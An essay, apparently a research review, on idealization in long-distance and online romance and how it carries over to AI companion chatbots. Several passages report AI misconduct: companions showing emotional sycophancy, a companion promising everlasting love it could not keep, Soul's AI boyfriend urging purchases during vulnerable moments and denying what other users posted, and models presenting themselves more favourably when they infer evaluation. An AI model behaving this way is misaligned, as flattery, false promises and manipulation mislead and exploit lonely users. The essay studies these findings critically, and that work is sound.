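Long-distance couples usually know each other in person and then rely on phones and computers for weeks or months. In a survey of 71 college couples, Stafford and others found that long-distance couples communicated less and idealized each other more than couples who lived near each other. People whose communication was more restricted also tended to have more positive images of their relationship. The researchers suggested that couples with little contact put off judging each other realistically.

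What couples talk about may matter as much as how often they talk. Macmillan's *Maintaining Romance Across Distance*, part of a textbook, describes work by Laura Stafford, some of it with Andy Merolla, in which long-distance couples scored higher than couples who lived near each other on love, positivity, agreement and the quality of their communication. One of Stafford's explanations is that couples who live apart often keep their conversations positive. A couple with one long call a week has good reason not to use it to discuss an unpaid bill, so each partner hears less that might spoil their view of the other.

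Stafford and Merolla found in 2007 that the long-distance couples who idealized each other most were the least stable once they lived near each other again, according to Pacific Standard's *The Upside of Longing*. This is some of the best evidence that idealization may not last once people know each other better, but it is a correlation. The couples who idealized each other most may have spent the least time together beforehand, or had more problems that they avoided discussing. Moving closer also brings other changes, such as a new job or less time alone, which could end a relationship even between people who saw each other accurately.

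Jiang and Hancock (2013), in *Absence Makes the Communication Grow Fonder*, examined how the closeness develops. For a week, 63 couples, about half of them long-distance, kept a diary of their conversations in person and by phone, video, text, instant message and email. They also recorded how much each partner had revealed and how intimate they felt. Long-distance couples felt more intimacy, which Jiang and Hancock attributed to their disclosing more about themselves and holding more idealized views of the relationship. How much each process contributed depended on the medium, including how many signals it carried and whether people replied in real time.

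Only the second of these processes is idealization. A partner who makes the effort to confide in someone every evening gives them real evidence of commitment. Jiang said in the journal's news release, quoted by Newsday, that long-distance couples try harder to communicate affection. Time also reported that the long-distance couples had been apart for an average of 17 months, so pairs who disliked the arrangement had probably split up before they could take part.

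Disclosure may even work against idealization. Lee and Pistole (2012), in *Predictors of Satisfaction in Geographically Close and Long-Distance Relationships*, surveyed 536 students. Students who disclosed more also idealized their partners more if the partner lived nearby, but not if the partner lived far away. One possible reason is that honest disclosure fills gaps that people in long-distance relationships would otherwise fill with flattering guesses. The survey can't establish this, but its results are a reason not to treat closeness and idealization as the same thing.

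Long-distance partners may be too optimistic about whether their relationships will last. *Relationship quality, commitment, and stability in long-distance relationships* (2013), a national study, compared long-distance and nearby partners in a sample of 870 people. The long-distance partners rated their relationships more highly, were more dedicated, felt less trapped and thought they were less likely to break up. By the follow-up, they had broken up just as often as the nearby partners. They were therefore too optimistic compared with the nearby partners, though it is possible that their predictions were about right and the nearby partners were too pessimistic. These predictions were also about the relationship, and someone can misjudge its future without misjudging their partner's character.

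### What corrects an idealized impression?

Hannah believes that Marcus is patient because he writes patiently in his messages. If she wants better evidence, she can look for something he did not write, such as a comment from his sister under a family photograph. Checking a person's claims against information that the person cannot easily manipulate is called warranting. Marcus can easily describe himself as patient, but it would be much harder to get his sister to say so in public if it weren't true.

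Scott and Fullwood report that readers do give more weight to such evidence than to what people say about themselves. Contradictory information on someone's social media page can make readers like that person less and feel less certain about them. Personality judgments based on Facebook profiles also tend to be accurate, even though the owners try to look good. Scott and Fullwood therefore doubt that the hyperpersonal model applies unchanged where readers can also see photographs, video and comments from friends.

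They also question whether people are good enough at selective self-presentation. Many people post selfies to make a good impression, yet viewers in one experiment found people in selfies less trustworthy and more narcissistic than people in photographs taken by someone else. Airbnb hosts seem more trustworthy in photographs that show several people, but only 13% of hosts use them. A person who misjudges the audience like this may come across worse online than in person, even if they completely control what they show.

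Evidence from third parties doesn't always make a profile's owner look worse. In one study that Scott and Fullwood cite, it made the owner seem more modest and popular. Warranting gives readers evidence that is harder to fake, but their prejudices still affect how they interpret it. When other people posted about a profile owner's heavy drinking and promiscuity, readers thought better of male owners and worse of female owners.

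Photographs and live conversation can help too. In Sumner and colleagues' survey, daters who had seen more photographs found that the other person's looks and behaviour were closer to what they expected. Those who had spoken by phone were no less surprised when they met, but they liked the other person more, perhaps because people tend to phone matches they already like. Daters whose first live meeting was by video were about as surprised as those who met in person, so video may supply much of what text leaves out.

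A date is still a fairly easy test, because both people have prepared for it. Living together shows how someone behaves when they are tired, bored or losing an argument, and how they divide up work that neither person wants to do. The Pacific Standard writer, whose own relationship was long-distance, pointed out that long conversations are little help when one partner is assembling Ikea furniture alone. If Marcus promises to water Hannah's tomatoes and then forgets, she learns something about him that she couldn't have learned from his messages. However, the evidence that chores and conflict correct idealization is indirect. It comes mainly from long-distance couples, who share few chores and have little conflict while apart, and who sometimes separate after moving closer. Moving closer also changes much else in their relationships, so it is hard to isolate the effect of chores and conflict.

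### Can idealization be good for couples?

Correcting a flattering impression of a partner may not always help the relationship. In two papers from 1996, Murray, Holmes and Griffin argued that positive illusions about a partner make relationships happier. In one, they asked dating and married couples to rate themselves and their partners on the same traits. People tended to rate their partner more favourably than the partner rated themselves, and those with more flattering views were more satisfied. In the other, they followed dating couples for a year. Couples who idealized each other were more likely to stay together, and people came to see themselves more as their partner saw them.

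The last finding resembles the behavioural confirmation described earlier. Someone who keeps hearing that they are generous may act more generously, so an impression that was too favourable at first may become roughly accurate. Favourable views of each other may also help a couple get through an argument, because each partner is readier to attribute the other's behaviour to a bad day than to their character.

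Neither paper shows that illusions cause happiness, because happy people may rate their partners more generously. The researchers also treated a partner's self-rating as the measure of reality, so some of what they called illusion may have been an accurate view of a modest partner who underrated themselves.

Their results conflict less with Stafford and Merolla's than they first appear to. Partners who see each other often can view each other generously while knowing each other's faults, and each has the chance to live up to the other's view. Partners who have been apart for a year may be just as generous because they have not had to face those faults. According to Pacific Standard, Stafford and Merolla concluded that a moderate amount of idealization is best. Idealization may be useful when nearby partners favourably interpret facts they both know, but it is risky when it depends on not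 knowing the facts.

### When does idealization appear?

Text-based communication may produce idealization only under certain conditions, which would help explain the mixed results. No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, so the evidence for them comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

The first is a reason to want the other person to be likeable. Sumner and colleagues cite work by Walther suggesting that idealization is strongest when people expect further contact. Online daters hope for a relationship, and long-distance partners already have one. Students who talk to a stranger for course credit have much less reason to idealize that person, which may partly explain why text did so badly in the experiments by Sprecher and by Leckfor and colleagues.

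The contact must also last long enough for an impression to grow, while remaining selective. In the 2010 interview experiment described earlier, impressions moved away from a false profile as the men wrote more, because the men had no reason to keep up the false picture. Long-distance couples may talk for months and still idealize each other if they leave out the dull and difficult parts. More messages should increase idealization only if the messages are mostly flattering.

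Text makes it possible to form a flattering impression of someone but doesn't guarantee it, because people also have to be able to present themselves well. In *How dating apps fail sexual minorities*, Chan and Chui interviewed 27 lesbian, gay and bisexual app users in Taiwan and described a "hyperpersonal failure" for each of the model's four parts, starting with a failure to present oneself. The apps had obstructed these users' search for a long-term partner.

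Finally, the idealized impression has to go uncorrected. Hannah's impression of Marcus is most likely to last if she never meets him, never hears from anyone who knows him, and never needs him to do anything difficult. Two people seldom stay in this position for long, because most people who like each other online want to meet. The daters in Sumner and colleagues' study had met after about two weeks, on average. Someone who grows fond of an AI companion has no such meeting ahead of them.

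## Which parts of the process carry over to an AI companion?

The hyperpersonal model describes two people who write to each other and have lives away from the screen. A chatbot writes like a correspondent but has no such life, so researchers can't assume that the model applies to it. In *AI-RP*, Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026) argue that the model is still a better starting point than the usual alternative, parasocial theory, which explains why television viewers feel they know a presenter. Unlike a presenter, a chatbot can answer, and its replies depend on what the user has just written.

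Rupprechter and colleagues' own framework, the AI relationship process, has four steps. A chatbot's characteristics shape how people perceive it, which shapes how they communicate with it, and that communication produces attachment or companionship. Two of the characteristics they list bear directly on idealization. People only encounter a chatbot through a screen, and it always replies. Hannah and Marcus, by contrast, could meet for coffee, and either could leave a message unanswered. Rupprechter and colleagues propose the framework but leave most of the testing to later work.

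The table compares how the four parts of Walther's model apply to people and to AI companions. It also lists what might correct a flattering impression.

| Part | Between two people | With an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Each writer leaves out unflattering parts of a real life | It has no other life to leave out, but people have chosen its appealing traits |
| Receiver | The reader guesses at the writer's character | The user guesses at a mind behind the replies |
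| Channel | Both have time to edit | The user has time to edit, and the companion needs none |
| Feedback | Each person's warmth encourages the other's | The companion adapts to the user, who can also rewrite it |
| Correction | Meetings, mutual friends, shared chores | Its mistakes, and the knowledge that it is a machine |

### Who selects what the companion shows?

When Hannah doesn't mention shouting at her neighbour, she hides something that happened. A chatbot has no private conduct to hide, and Rupprechter and colleagues suggest that it arguably has no underlying self to disclose. But people still choose an appealing persona for it, and they do much of this before the user's first message.

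The company that runs a companion adds its own design on top of the model's training. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, describes how Replika gives users a lengthy survey about their desires and mental health when they set up their companion. Knox and colleagues report that the designers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion, wanted it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate".

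The user can then choose further traits. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, most of them young Chinese women. Nineteen had considered their own emotional needs when they designed or chose their partner. One, who described herself as a bit withdrawn, had made hers lively and enthusiastic. Users can also change a companion that disappoints them. A survey in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) lists several ways, including asking it to behave differently, editing its memory and moving it to another model. In the study *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people could adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, and those who saw it as a partner moved it towards their ideal conversational companion. Hannah can't adjust Marcus in these ways, and he has to guess what she would like.

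An appealing companion need not be agreeable. Customization gives people more of what they want, and some of them want resistance. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people why they had customized a chatbot and identified a wish for pushback as one of the motives. One woman in Pang and colleagues' study modelled her companion on a man who had rejected her, and wrote into its instructions that he did not like her. When she asked to be his girlfriend, the chatbot said no.

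An AI companion can also keep up an agreeable manner more easily than a person can. Knox and colleagues point out that displaying feelings they don't have drains people, which limits how far and how long they can do it. Marcus will eventually have a bad evening and send a curt reply. A chatbot need not lapse in this way, although poor design or a change of model can make its tone slip.

The user is a sender too, and the evidence is mixed on whether users try to look good to an AI. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees felt obliged to seem positive with a human partner but could show the AI his laziness and shortcomings. But Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed a woman who was reluctant to give her companion a camera, partly because she wanted to "look my best" for it. Marcus's admiration depends on how Hannah presents herself. If a companion is warm whatever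 the user reveals, self-presentation matters less, because the user doesn't have to seem better than they are to earn that warmth.

### What does the user have to guess?

Hannah fills gaps in what she knows about Marcus's life, such as how he treats his family. The woman who talks to her chatbot every evening has no such gaps, because the chatbot has no family. She may instead wonder whether it noticed that she was tired, or whether it would miss her. If her guesses are too generous, she is crediting it with more understanding than it has, as well as forming a flattering view of its character.

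Rupprechter and colleagues propose that people perceive a chatbot in two ways at once. They respond automatically to its apparent responsiveness, much as they see goals in simple shapes moving on a screen, while also knowing that it is a machine. Perception can shift between the two, as it does with an optical illusion. Knowing they are talking to a machine is a check that Hannah lacks, since nothing about Marcus suggests that nobody is there.

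Knowing how a companion works may be only a weak check on idealization. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, so they understood the technology unusually well. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, a timer she had set activated the companion, and it searched the school's website. She was moved, because although she knew she had programmed the activation, she regarded the search as the companion's own decision. Feng and colleagues argue that users see autonomy exactly where the code leaves the action up to the model. Because this woman knew how the timer worked, she was left to guess why the companion had searched for the school, not why it had activated. These women were already in committed relationships with their companions, and a sceptical engineer might have reacted differently.

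Some AI companions leave users less to guess. One man in Pang and colleagues' study chose a character that displays its unspoken thoughts beside its speech. He liked not having to work out what it wanted, something he had needed to do with his former girlfriend. But the same model generates both the thoughts and the speech, so the thoughts add detail to his picture of the character without giving him independent evidence about it.

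### Does it matter that the companion answers at once?

A companion's user can edit just as Hannah does. The companion usually answers within seconds, but its training partly serves the same purpose as editing by making bitter replies less likely.

Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Y Social*, predicted the opposite for a simulated social network they had built, in which language models play the users. They reasoned that models might be less prone than people to selective self-presentation because they react immediately, and that this could lead to fewer idealized impressions. They added that someone would have to instruct the models to avoid a positive bias in their language. Their prediction concerns models writing to one another, and they did not test it.

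The prediction relies on Walther's claim about delay, which has held up less well than the rest of his account. Models also seem to present themselves favourably without any delay. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), researchers gave models personality tests and varied the number of questions. GPT-4's answers shifted towards socially desirable traits by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and Llama 3's by 0.98. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), such shifts occur once models can infer that they are being evaluated.

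The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a closer parallel with selective self-presentation. Models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when researchers asked directly, but reported them when asked indirectly. This work used older models and questionnaires, so it can't show how a current companion behaves with a lonely user. It does show that a quick answer can still be flattering. Rossetti and colleagues might be right about a model without a positive bias, but companies that sell companionship have little reason to offer one.

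Students in Walther's 2007 experiment tended to edit more when writing to someone desirable. An AI companion can be trained to be pleasant to everybody, so it need not single anyone out. A user who takes its charm as a personal compliment would be making the same sort of mistake as the people who thought a confederate's scripted disclosures reflected their relationship.

### How do the user and the companion influence each other?

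Hannah and Marcus each respond to the other's warmth. A companion adapts too, because each reply takes account of the conversation so far. Some companions also keep notes. Feng and colleagues examined the code of twelve open-source projects and found that a companion app called Miru stores the model's impressions of the user. GAIA, an assistant, stores only what users say about themselves. If Miru records that a woman is fragile, later replies may treat her as fragile although she never confirmed it. She could then begin to act fragile, which would be behavioural confirmation.

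In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues studied how closely AI companions follow their users' emotions. They collected screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about AI companions. One program turned the images into text, and another scored each message for eight emotions. The main analysis covers 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed at least one strong emotion.

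The chatbots tended to reply with the emotion the user had just expressed. The link was consistent but modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and 0.23 just after a strong emotion. The chatbots also expressed slightly more love, joy and optimism than the users did, and slightly less anger and disgust. When a user was sad, the reply was typically less joyful but more optimistic, as a consoling friend's might be. To check that the chatbots were responding to their particular conversations, the researchers compared the real pairs with random pairs of users and chatbots from different conversations. Emotions moved together more closely in the real pairs (Cohen's d = 0.74).

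Chu and colleagues also found that the chatbots played along in 60–70% of their replies to sexual and violent messages, and in 45% of their replies to harassment. These figures are rough, because the program that sorted the replies matched human judgments only 61% of the time. The chatbots did not copy the users' style: when users swore, they wrote that they were smiling or nodding. Chu and colleagues call the overall pattern emotional sycophancy.

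That name fits only some of the findings. Matching a bereaved person's sadness is ordinary warmth, and many of the conversations were role-play, in which the chatbot is supposed to play along. The random pairings are also a weak baseline, since any two parties discussing the same event will show related emotions. A comparison with human friends would have been more informative. People also chose which screenshots to post, half of the conversations had six messages or fewer, and the chatbots are now several years old.

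The study also covers only half of the loop. It shows that companions respond to users' emotions, but not that users come to think more highly of the companion as a result. Rupprechter and colleagues' framework doesn't cover the whole loop either, since it runs only from the chatbot's characteristics to the relationship. They suggest that other researchers could add effects in the opposite direction, and they leave the role of sycophantic design to future work.

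An invented example shows why the strength of such a loop would matter. Suppose the woman's first impression of her chatbot is 1 point too favourable. She writes warmly because of it, the chatbot replies in kind, and this adds a fraction g of that point to her impression. The next exchange adds the same fraction of what the last one added, and so on:

total excess = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

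The excess levels off at 5 points if g is 0.8, at 2 if g is 0.5, and at 1.25 if g is 0.2. Lowering g from 0.8 to 0.5, perhaps because the chatbot sometimes disagreed, would therefore reduce the excess by 3 points, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce it by only 0.75. If feedback works like this, friction would reduce the excess most where the loop is strongest.

Nobody has measured g, either for chatbots or for people, and a real loop need not follow the formula. It may saturate, for instance. If the woman rates her chatbot on a 7-point scale and an accurate rating would be 4, she can't end up 5 points too high. The loop could also reduce the initial error. In the interview experiment described earlier, longer text chats moved impressions further from a false profile, so something was correcting them. A negative g would represent this, and at −0.5 the initial error of 1 point would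 shrink to about 0.67.

To estimate g, researchers would need to measure people's impressions repeatedly and compare them with what both sides wrote in between. Questionnaires alone could mislead them, because some questions about interaction also measure attachment. Rupprechter and colleagues criticize a popular measure of interaction with chatbots for including the statement "My Replika is like a friend", which already describes a relationship. Researchers who use it to predict attachment partly measure the same thing twice. In earlier work by Rupprechter and Dienlin, measuring behaviour instead reduced the association between interaction and attachment from 0.73 to 0.20.

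### What could correct the impression?

Hannah might meet Marcus, hear about him from his sister or see how he behaves when he is tired. The woman with the chatbot can do none of these things, because it has no life outside the app for her to observe or for a mutual friend to describe.

AURA Lab's *hyperpersonal model*, a university summary of the research, describes a 2001 experiment in which adding a partner's photograph reduced the intimacy that long-term online teams had built through text. An AI companion's picture is less likely to have this effect if the company designed it to appeal or the user chose it, but a companion's voice can sometimes reduce intimacy. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees stopped dating AI whenever the voice disappointed her, but she would then change the model and try again.

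Some companions simulate a life of their own. Replika keeps a diary, which, according to *Playing Games with My Heart*, reinforces the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. Feng and colleagues examined the code of a companion called pulse, which runs its model on a timer and has it choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user and resting. The program saves a record each time, even if the model rests. Another program, dylan-heartbeat, writes diary entries about the times it decided not to message the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the model those entries again.

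None of this amounts to warranting, because the companion's own model generates the evidence about its day. It is as if Marcus had written his sister's comment for her. One woman in Feng and colleagues' study came closer to giving her companion a separate life by connecting it to email so it could write to pen pals. In principle, a pen pal could tell her something about the companion that she didn't know. But she hoped it would keep some of the letters private from her, so she was unlikely to use them as a check.

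Other users may also be a source of information. Members of the Chinese forum that Pang and colleagues studied compare settings and discuss what changed after a model update. They can tell the woman how the underlying model usually behaves, which might show her that its endearments are common. But they don't know her particular companion, and they also exchange advice on writing more effective prompts.

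A companion's mistakes are the most plentiful evidence against an idealized impression of it. When a chatbot misunderstands a simple story, its user has a reason to think less of it, but whether they do depends on what they blame. One woman told Feng and colleagues that she felt hurt when her companion failed to understand or remember her, but she saw these failures as engineering problems and said, "He himself isn't like that." Skjuve and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its failures. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described model changes and deleted histories as losses or replacements rather than as ordinary technical faults. Someone who sees an update as the loss of a partner may go on idealizing the earlier version.

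Users may also be able to undo a disappointment. Knox and colleagues describe rollback, which resets a companion to an earlier state and erases everything since. They speculate that people might use it to avoid conflicts instead of learning to repair them. Hannah and Marcus would both remember a quarrel, but after a rollback only the user would remember it and could choose to disregard it.

### Can anyone be wrong about an invented character?

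Suppose the woman names her chatbot Theo and writes in its instructions that he is patient. If she later says that Theo is patient, it is hard to see how she could be mistaken, any more than a novelist could be mistaken about a character. Marcus, by contrast, was patient or impatient before Hannah formed an opinion of him. If idealization is a gap between an impression and a person, it seems the woman can't idealize Theo, because there is no person. Rupprechter and colleagues doubt that a chatbot has an underlying self, which supports this objection.

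The objection is right about some beliefs. A user who enjoys Theo as a character in a story they are helping to write has no false belief to correct.

But the woman probably has other beliefs about Theo that her instructions can't make true. She may believe that he would tell her if she were being unfair. A researcher could test this by describing to the chatbot a quarrel with her sister in which she was plainly at fault. She may also believe that he takes her side because he knows her so well. The researcher could test that by describing the same quarrel from a new account with no shared history. She may also count on him to be there next year, but that depends on the company. Knox and colleagues note that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main interface when it introduced GPT-5, and some users mourned it.

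People can therefore idealize an AI companion by expecting too much of its behaviour or by explaining that behaviour too flatteringly, even if they invented the character themselves. They can make both mistakes about another person too, but Marcus has a character for Hannah to discover, while much of Theo's is whatever the woman and the company have written.

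## Do people idealize their AI companions?

Interviews can reveal both mistakes, expecting too much of a companion and explaining its behaviour too flatteringly, because people often recount what they believed and what happened next. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *She's Like a Person but Better*, combined 30 interviews with a survey of 202 people. The table lists its interviews alongside three other studies. Xiaohongshu (RedNote) is a Chinese social app.

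| Study | Interviewees | Recruitment | Strongest finding on idealization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Arc of Artificial Romance* | 16 people who had an AI partner between the ages of 18 and 25 | Reddit, Discord, Xiaohongshu, and messages to people who had posted about their experiences | Companions raised users' standards for human partners, sometimes usefully and sometimes unrealistically |
| *Fast-Food Intimacy* | 15 women and one gay man, aged 19 to 38, who had used Soul's AI boyfriend for at least three weeks | Xiaohongshu | Some users wanted more from human partners even though the AI often let them down |
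| Pang and colleagues | 30 people, mostly young women, in ongoing AI romances | Xiaohongshu | Users explained away failures in order to protect the relationship |
| Manoli and colleagues | 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users, each active for more than three hours a week | Prolific (a site for paid research volunteers), Facebook, Reddit and Discord | Strong attachment often went with doubts that the chatbot had "real" human qualities |

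These studies recruited mainly where enthusiasts gather. Pang and colleagues also required at least ten posts or comments about the AI partner and an ongoing relationship, which ruled out anyone who had become disillusioned and left. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* is more balanced in this respect, because six of its 16 relationships had ended. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) argues that studying such unusual groups can deepen our understanding of how consumers behave. That is reasonable, but the interviews can't show how common idealization is, only how it happens.

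### Do users have flattering impressions of their companions?

Many people speak glowingly of their AI companions. A 52-year-old man who considered himself married to his Replika told Manoli and colleagues that she was like a person but better. A woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described her companion, a fictional professor in her own field, as pretty much her ideal type.

Some of this praise is accurate. One of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees, a divorced 43-year-old man, stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his Replika. He said people come with drawbacks, such as medical problems or a pet he is allergic to. A Replika has neither, so he may have a low opinion of dating without idealizing his chatbot.

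Other beliefs proved too favourable. A 23-year-old woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had a companion that ran on Anthropic's Claude. It had promised to love her forever and told her that any Claude that turned cold would not be hers. After a change in safety policy, it began to decline intimate conversation. When she reminded it of the promise, it answered that it couldn't guarantee to stay the same because the company could alter it at any time. She asked whether it was now being dishonest. She had relied on a promise that the chatbot had never been able to keep, which is idealization in the strict sense. By contrast, one of Pang and colleagues' interviewees scolded her AI partner for trying to please her by promising things he couldn't do.

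An adoring companion can also make a bad impression. Soul's AI boyfriend called one woman "baby" from the start, which she found forced. Several others were also uncomfortable because they expected closeness to grow slowly. When one asked him to slow down, he replied that he was her husband. Soul had modelled him on the "bossy CEO" of popular romance fiction, a powerful man who is possessive but protective. Users who may have enjoyed that character in a novel found him condescending in conversation. Soul had complete control over how he presented himself but still misjudged its audience, much as people do with selfies.

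### Do users credit their companions with too much understanding?

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users. The Replika users rated their chatbot much higher on having a mind (Cohen's d = 1.19) and on sentience, meaning the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering (d = 1.09). About 28% of them believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users. But the two groups were almost equally willing to rely on their chatbot's competence, for example by taking its advice about school or work (d = 0.05).

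Replika's design may have encouraged these beliefs, but its users were also more inclined to see minds in machines generally (d = 0.50) and to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit (d = 0.76). People with such views may be more likely to choose Replika.

The ratings also can't show who was wrong, since there is no agreed test for sentience. Understanding is easier to test, and daily life sometimes tests it by accident. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* found her companion very responsive to her emotions. But when she told him during a quarrel that she was going to bed and said goodnight, he just said goodnight back. A partner who understood her would probably have realized that she was angry. Another woman's companion gave her what seemed like the right answers to her worries, but she couldn't tell whether they were right or just what she wanted to hear.

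Users can also read too much into a coincidence. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees asked her AI partner a question she had once asked someone she loved, and it gave exactly the same answer. She was astonished and felt she had found a soulmate. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing will often give an answer that many people would give, so the match is weak evidence of a special bond.

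When Pang and colleagues asked interviewees to describe their relationships, 12 called them virtual and four called them real. The other 14 said their relationships were both, or had moved from virtual to real. Not everyone who said "real" was over-attributing. One of the four, a young man, said that his companion's empathy might not be genuine but that he felt respected when they talked. He is well placed to judge whether he felt respected. Another interviewee knew that her partner was a server somewhere and still felt butterflies when it asked about her day.

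Four of the 16 people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* wondered whether their companion could cross into the physical world or join them after death, or firmly believed that it could. One man, cycling home in tears, thought he heard something and stopped to look around for her. The sample is far too small to show how common such beliefs are. Even if the researchers had picked participants at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Beliefs like these can also come and go. Another man in the study said he starts to think of his companion as a real person when he is depressed, though he knows this isn't so. A single questionnaire might classify him either way, depending on the day he filled it in.

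### Does the impression come from the companion or from the user?

If users fill gaps as the hyperpersonal model suggests, they should bring some of the same impression to any chatbot they talk to. Hwang, Li and colleagues partly tested this in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They first surveyed 303 companion users about how they saw and related to their own companions. They then had 110 of these users chat once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a generic chatbot, and rate it after each session. About three quarters of the 110 stayed in the study.

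At first, people saw Study Bot differently from their own companions. The difference shrank quickly, and from the third week their views of Study Bot began to converge on their views of their companions. How someone saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot.

This fits the idea that much of the impression comes from the user. Suppose the woman who talks to her chatbot every evening believes it understands her because they have spent months together. If she would believe nearly the same of a generic chatbot after three conversations, those months probably matter less than she thinks.

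Other explanations are possible. Study Bot received the logs of earlier sessions, so it did know more about each person by the third week. It may also have behaved much like the companions, in which case similar ratings would be accurate. People who disliked it may have been more likely to drop out, and the study had no comparison group of people without companions. For someone who thought little of their own companion, convergence would mean thinking less of Study Bot, so it doesn't necessarily show improvement.

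The study also didn't measure idealization. Hwang and colleagues list about 20 concepts, including agency, attachment and honesty in disclosure, and Manoli and colleagues used more than 30 measures, but neither list includes a scale of idealization. Researchers could not use Murray, Holmes and Griffin's method for couples unchanged, because it relied on the partner's self-ratings, and a chatbot's description of itself may only repeat instructions written by the user or the company. Ratings by outsiders would be a better check.

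### Do users raise their standards for other people?

The interviews provide more evidence of raised standards than of the other two kinds of idealization. Some users learned from a companion what they wanted in a human partner. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had dated a man who never listened to her. The chatbot did, which changed her idea of whom she wanted to date. A man whose mother didn't know how to comfort him realized that he needed a partner who could. A third interviewee's companion, which another user had based on a character in a book, turned out to be possessive, and she resolved to look out for this in men. These standards are higher than before, but plenty of people could meet them.

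The same users sometimes also formed unrealistic standards. The man who wanted comfort also wished for a partner a little more obedient, because he had created his companion and it accepted him unconditionally. The woman with the possessive companion said he had distorted her sense of reality. He was a multimillionaire with a sports car and a mansion, and for a while she thought such men might be easy to find.

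Someone who thinks no human can match a companion may also ask less of people. The woman with the fictional professor said nobody in her life came close to him. She thought that, having experienced an ideal relationship, she could accept a loveless marriage if her family arranged one. On a questionnaire about what people look for in a spouse, she might appear to have low standards.

*Fast-Food Intimacy* calls the change in expectations the "ideal partner effect". Soul's users developed higher standards for partners offline, lost interest in dating, and worried about where this would lead. They knew that the AI boyfriend had a shallow memory and relied on scripted lines, but human partners couldn't match his unwavering attention.

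Pang and colleagues found people making similar comparisons between AI and human partners. One woman called her AI partner her soulmate and her husband a daily necessity. Another said that she had become more self-centred and now got upset as soon as a friend disagreed with her. Her therapist, who had first suggested that she chat with AI, later advised her to rely on it less. A third woman, however, said that her relationship with her human partner had improved because the AI relieved some of her stress.

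Regularly spending time with both AI companions and people may keep expectations realistic. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought her standards had risen slightly, but that doing both gave her a clearer sense of what people can and cannot do. Nearly all the Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed.

It is hard to tell from these accounts how much the companions changed people's standards. Many users had turned to AI after a breakup, a betrayal or years of neglect, and any of these could make someone more demanding. The woman who wanted a man who listens may have wanted that as much because of her ex-boyfriend as because of the chatbot. Randomized experiments can separate these causes better, but they have tested short-term use of a sycophantic chatbot, not months-long romances.

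### How do relationships with AI compare with human ones?

Most of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed described an emotional connection at least as strong as those they had with people. One might expect this if AI companionship intensified idealization.

But who ends up in such a sample could produce the same result. Someone unhappy with an AI partner can delete the app, while children or a mortgage may keep people in an unhappy marriage. People who still use a companion for hours every week are therefore likely to be unusually contented with it.

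Nor do higher ratings always mean more idealization. Suppose that people rate the intimacy of their AI relationships at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and that of their relationships in person at 6.2. Suppose also that well-informed outsiders would rate the AI relationships at 4 and the relationships in person at 6. These figures are all invented, but they show what a comparison of ratings leaves out:

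excess with AI = 5.5 − 4 = 1.5

excess in person = 6.2 − 6 = 0.2

In that case, people would be idealizing the AI relationships far more, even though they rated them lower. If outsiders instead gave both kinds of relationship a 6, the AI users would be underrating theirs. Researchers could not tell these two situations apart by surveying only the people in the relationships.

### What spoils the impression?

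Forgetting is one of the most frequent complaints. Soul's AI boyfriend once called a woman by someone else's name, and she felt that he didn't know who she was. Another user found that he often lost track of everything when she switched from text to voice. He also referred to things that had never happened. One of the researchers recorded in a diary of her own conversations with him that he called her skinny and insisted she had sent him a photograph. A man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* stopped confiding in his companion about arguments with his mother because he would have had to explain the background again.

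Forgetting is especially damaging because a companion's memory is one of the main reasons people feel understood. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees said that when his AI partner suggested films and exhibitions they had talked about, he felt that it truly existed. When a companion like this forgets, the user loses some evidence that it cares, as well as a convenience.

Replies that sound scripted can have a similar effect. When one man brought up being bullied by a classmate, his companion replied that it wasn't interested in talking about that. He said it was like talking to a wall. Soul's AI boyfriend sometimes recommended purchases in the middle of an emotional conversation. It suggested that one woman buy a virtual teddy bear ice cream when she was feeling vulnerable. Another woman asked why an AI boyfriend who was supposed to be a CEO needed her money.

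Soul's users were all talking to the same AI boyfriend, so they could also compare their conversations. They discovered that he was using the same endearments with many women at once, and some began to see him as a "player". The researcher who kept the diary found other women calling themselves his wife. When she confronted him, he denied it. This is the closest example of warranting in these studies, because the AI boyfriend could tailor what he told her but not what other women posted about him.

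Model updates can change a companion's whole manner overnight. One interviewee told Pang and colleagues that, after an update, her lover seemed to have been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face. Pang and colleagues also describe how Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Users wrote of grief like that of losing a human partner, and the company later restored the feature for existing users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* uses the term "identity discontinuity" for the loss of the sense that a companion is still the same one after such changes.

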